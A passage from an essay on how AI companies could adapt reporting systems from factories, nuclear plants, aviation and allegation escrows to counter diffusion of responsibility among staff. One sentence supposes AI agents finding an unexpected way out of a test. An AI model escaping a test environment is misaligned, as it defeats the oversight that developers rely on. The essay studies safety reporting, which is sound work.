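It is less clear that the cord itself counters diffusion of responsibility. On an assembly line, a worker is often the only person who can see a particular fault, so responsibility is already clear. At an AI company, 30 people may read the same test results, and if all of them are allowed to stop the test, each can still wait for someone else to do it. Authority to stop work is therefore most useful when a named person is also required to make the decision if nobody else has.

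The cord also helps only with problems that workers can see. General Motors had observed Toyota's methods in a joint factory that opened in California in 1984, but the weakness in the Cobalt's ignition switch was in its design, so an assembly worker could fit the switch perfectly and notice nothing wrong.

For AI, the closest proposal is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which covers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive field. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The proposal also recommends that staff report dangerous abilities well before they reach the level that would require a pause. An employee could then report something odd without having to decide whether to halt an expensive project. The proposal draws on interviews with experts, and nobody has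 tried it.

The disruption from false alarms depends mostly on how quickly somebody responds. If 200 employees can pause tests and each does so needlessly once every two years, there will be 100 needless pauses a year. If a responder clears each one in half an hour, the company loses 50 hours of testing. If each has to wait three days for a committee, the company loses 300 days, spread over many tests, and managers will soon start asking who keeps pausing them.

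Most AI tests and training runs should be easier to pause than a car factory, because engineers can save the progress and restart later. Stopping a product that millions of people are using is harder to justify on one employee's doubt. Norman warns that dedicated workers will defeat any safety measure that keeps them from finishing their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. A research team with a deadline might move its test to a system that has no pause button.

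### Recording every concern

US nuclear regulations require plant operators to identify and correct defects promptly. Operators must also find the cause of serious defects and prevent them from recurring. Plants do this through corrective action programmes. An employee who notices a problem, from a leaking valve to a confusing instruction, files a short report. A group of reviewers ranks the report by importance and assigns it to someone with a deadline for responding. It stays open until that person records the outcome.

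Because writing the report is an ordinary part of the job, an employee need not wonder whether it is her place to complain. The record also shows whether anyone has already reported the problem, which participants in the seizure experiment could not find out. If she finds no report, she can no longer assume that a colleague has dealt with it.

If she does find a report, she may wrongly conclude that the problem is under control. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining at that spot. Staff had recorded acid deposits on the lid for years, and the programme had collected their warnings. But the people who handled the warnings treated the deposits as a routine nuisance, much as GM's engineers treated the stalling cars.

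Reviewers therefore need to look beyond whether a report was answered, check for repeated reports of the same problem, and ask why earlier answers did not end it. They should also welcome duplicates, since a fourth report of acid on the lid is evidence that the first three answers were wrong.

A company can record every report with few staff, but it would need many more to investigate them all. If 1,000 employees each file five reports a year and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. Spending two days on each report would take about 45 people. Most reports therefore need a quick answer, and the quality of the programme depends on how well reviewers choose which ones to investigate further.

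Some employees will file reports to protect themselves. An engineer who writes "possible anomaly in test logs" can later show that she raised the matter, even if her note was too vague for anyone to understand the danger. Reviewers can send vague reports back with questions, but if a company makes the form too demanding, it will receive fewer reports.

AI companies already track software faults in much the same way, so they could adopt the method easily. It would work less well for them, though, because AI researchers often disagree about what normal behaviour is, while a nuclear plant has written limits for temperatures, pressures and the condition of its parts. Federal inspectors also work at every US nuclear plant and can read its reports. If an AI company ignored its own log, no outsider could read it unless the company gave outside assessors access.

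Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a channel for dissent that must resolve concerns as well as record them. A representative would argue the case so that the employee can remain anonymous. The channel would help someone whose report comes back marked "no action needed". Hastings-Woodhouse's model for urgent dangers is a US government system that has carried critical intelligence to the president and other leaders since 1959. In its first year, that system reportedly cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This shows that an organisation can deliver warnings faster, but not that more people will decide to send them.

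### Telling a body outside the company

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline's crew.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA reports of mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA has no power to punish them. Its analysts can call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and send warnings to the people who can fix the problem.

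Filing a report can also protect the person who files it. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Each person needs her own report to qualify, so a co-pilot who leaves the reporting to the captain isn't protected. In Diekmann's game, everyone benefits equally from one volunteer, but here part of the benefit goes only to those who report, which gives people a reason not to wait for each other.

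Protecting people who report from penalties is a plausible remedy for diffusion, but NASA's large collection of reports doesn't prove that it works, since many people might have reported without the protection. The incentive is also strongest for people who made the mistake themselves, because a mechanic who notices someone else's error has no penalty to escape.

The system is too slow for emergencies and can't order anyone to act. It is good at finding problems that recur at different companies, which could be useful to AI developers. If agents at one company find an unexpected way out of a test, agents elsewhere may find it too, and each company's staff may think their case is isolated.

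Two parts of the design would be hard to copy. The aviation regulator can offer pilots leniency because it licenses them, but no regulator licenses AI researchers, so companies would have to promise not to discipline employees who report their own mistakes. Staff might reasonably doubt that promise. The outside body would also need people who understand unreleased models and can keep them secret. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, an engineer at another company could often guess where a report came from even with names removed. The statutory channels in California and the European Union accept reports from insiders, but they mainly serve to identify dangers and violations at a particular company, whereas NASA looks for lessons that others can use.

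### Holding reports until somebody else agrees

A witness who might speak up if someone else went first could leave her report with an intermediary. Ayres and Unkovic call this an allegation escrow in *Information Escrows* (2012). In their example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint with instructions to send it to the authorities only if at least one other person makes an allegation against the same individual. Until then, nobody else learns of it. The escrow is meant to reduce the disadvantage of going first.

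Organisers of a joint letter use the same idea when they collect signatures privately. An escrow goes further because witnesses don't need to know each other or agree on a text. This could lead a frightened employee at an AI company to report a concern they would otherwise keep to themselves.

But waiting for a second report is dangerous when the first one is correct. In Diekmann's game with ten witnesses and the same payoffs as before, at least one witness reports in about 92% of cases, but at least two report in only 70%. If an escrow released reports only in pairs, each witness would have to deposit one about 36% of the time, instead of 23%, for reports to get through as often as they do in the ordinary channel. And if only one person has seen the danger, the escrow will never release her report.

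Matching reports is also harder for technical dangers than for harassment. Two complaints about the same manager contain the same name, but one engineer may report strange network traffic and another an odd log message without either realising that the same agents caused both. The intermediary would have to understand the technology well enough to connect the two reports.

An escrow could add to diffusion of responsibility if each witness assumes the escrow already holds enough reports. An employee who has deposited a report may also feel that she has done her part, as someone who signs a joint letter may.

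A time limit would reduce these risks. After three days, for example, the intermediary could tell the employee that nobody else had reported the problem and ask whether to send her report without her name. She would then know that she can't rely on anyone else, and in Campos-Mercade's experiment, knowing this made willing people more likely to act. The company should state on the form that staff should not use an escrow for a danger that could cause serious harm within those three days.
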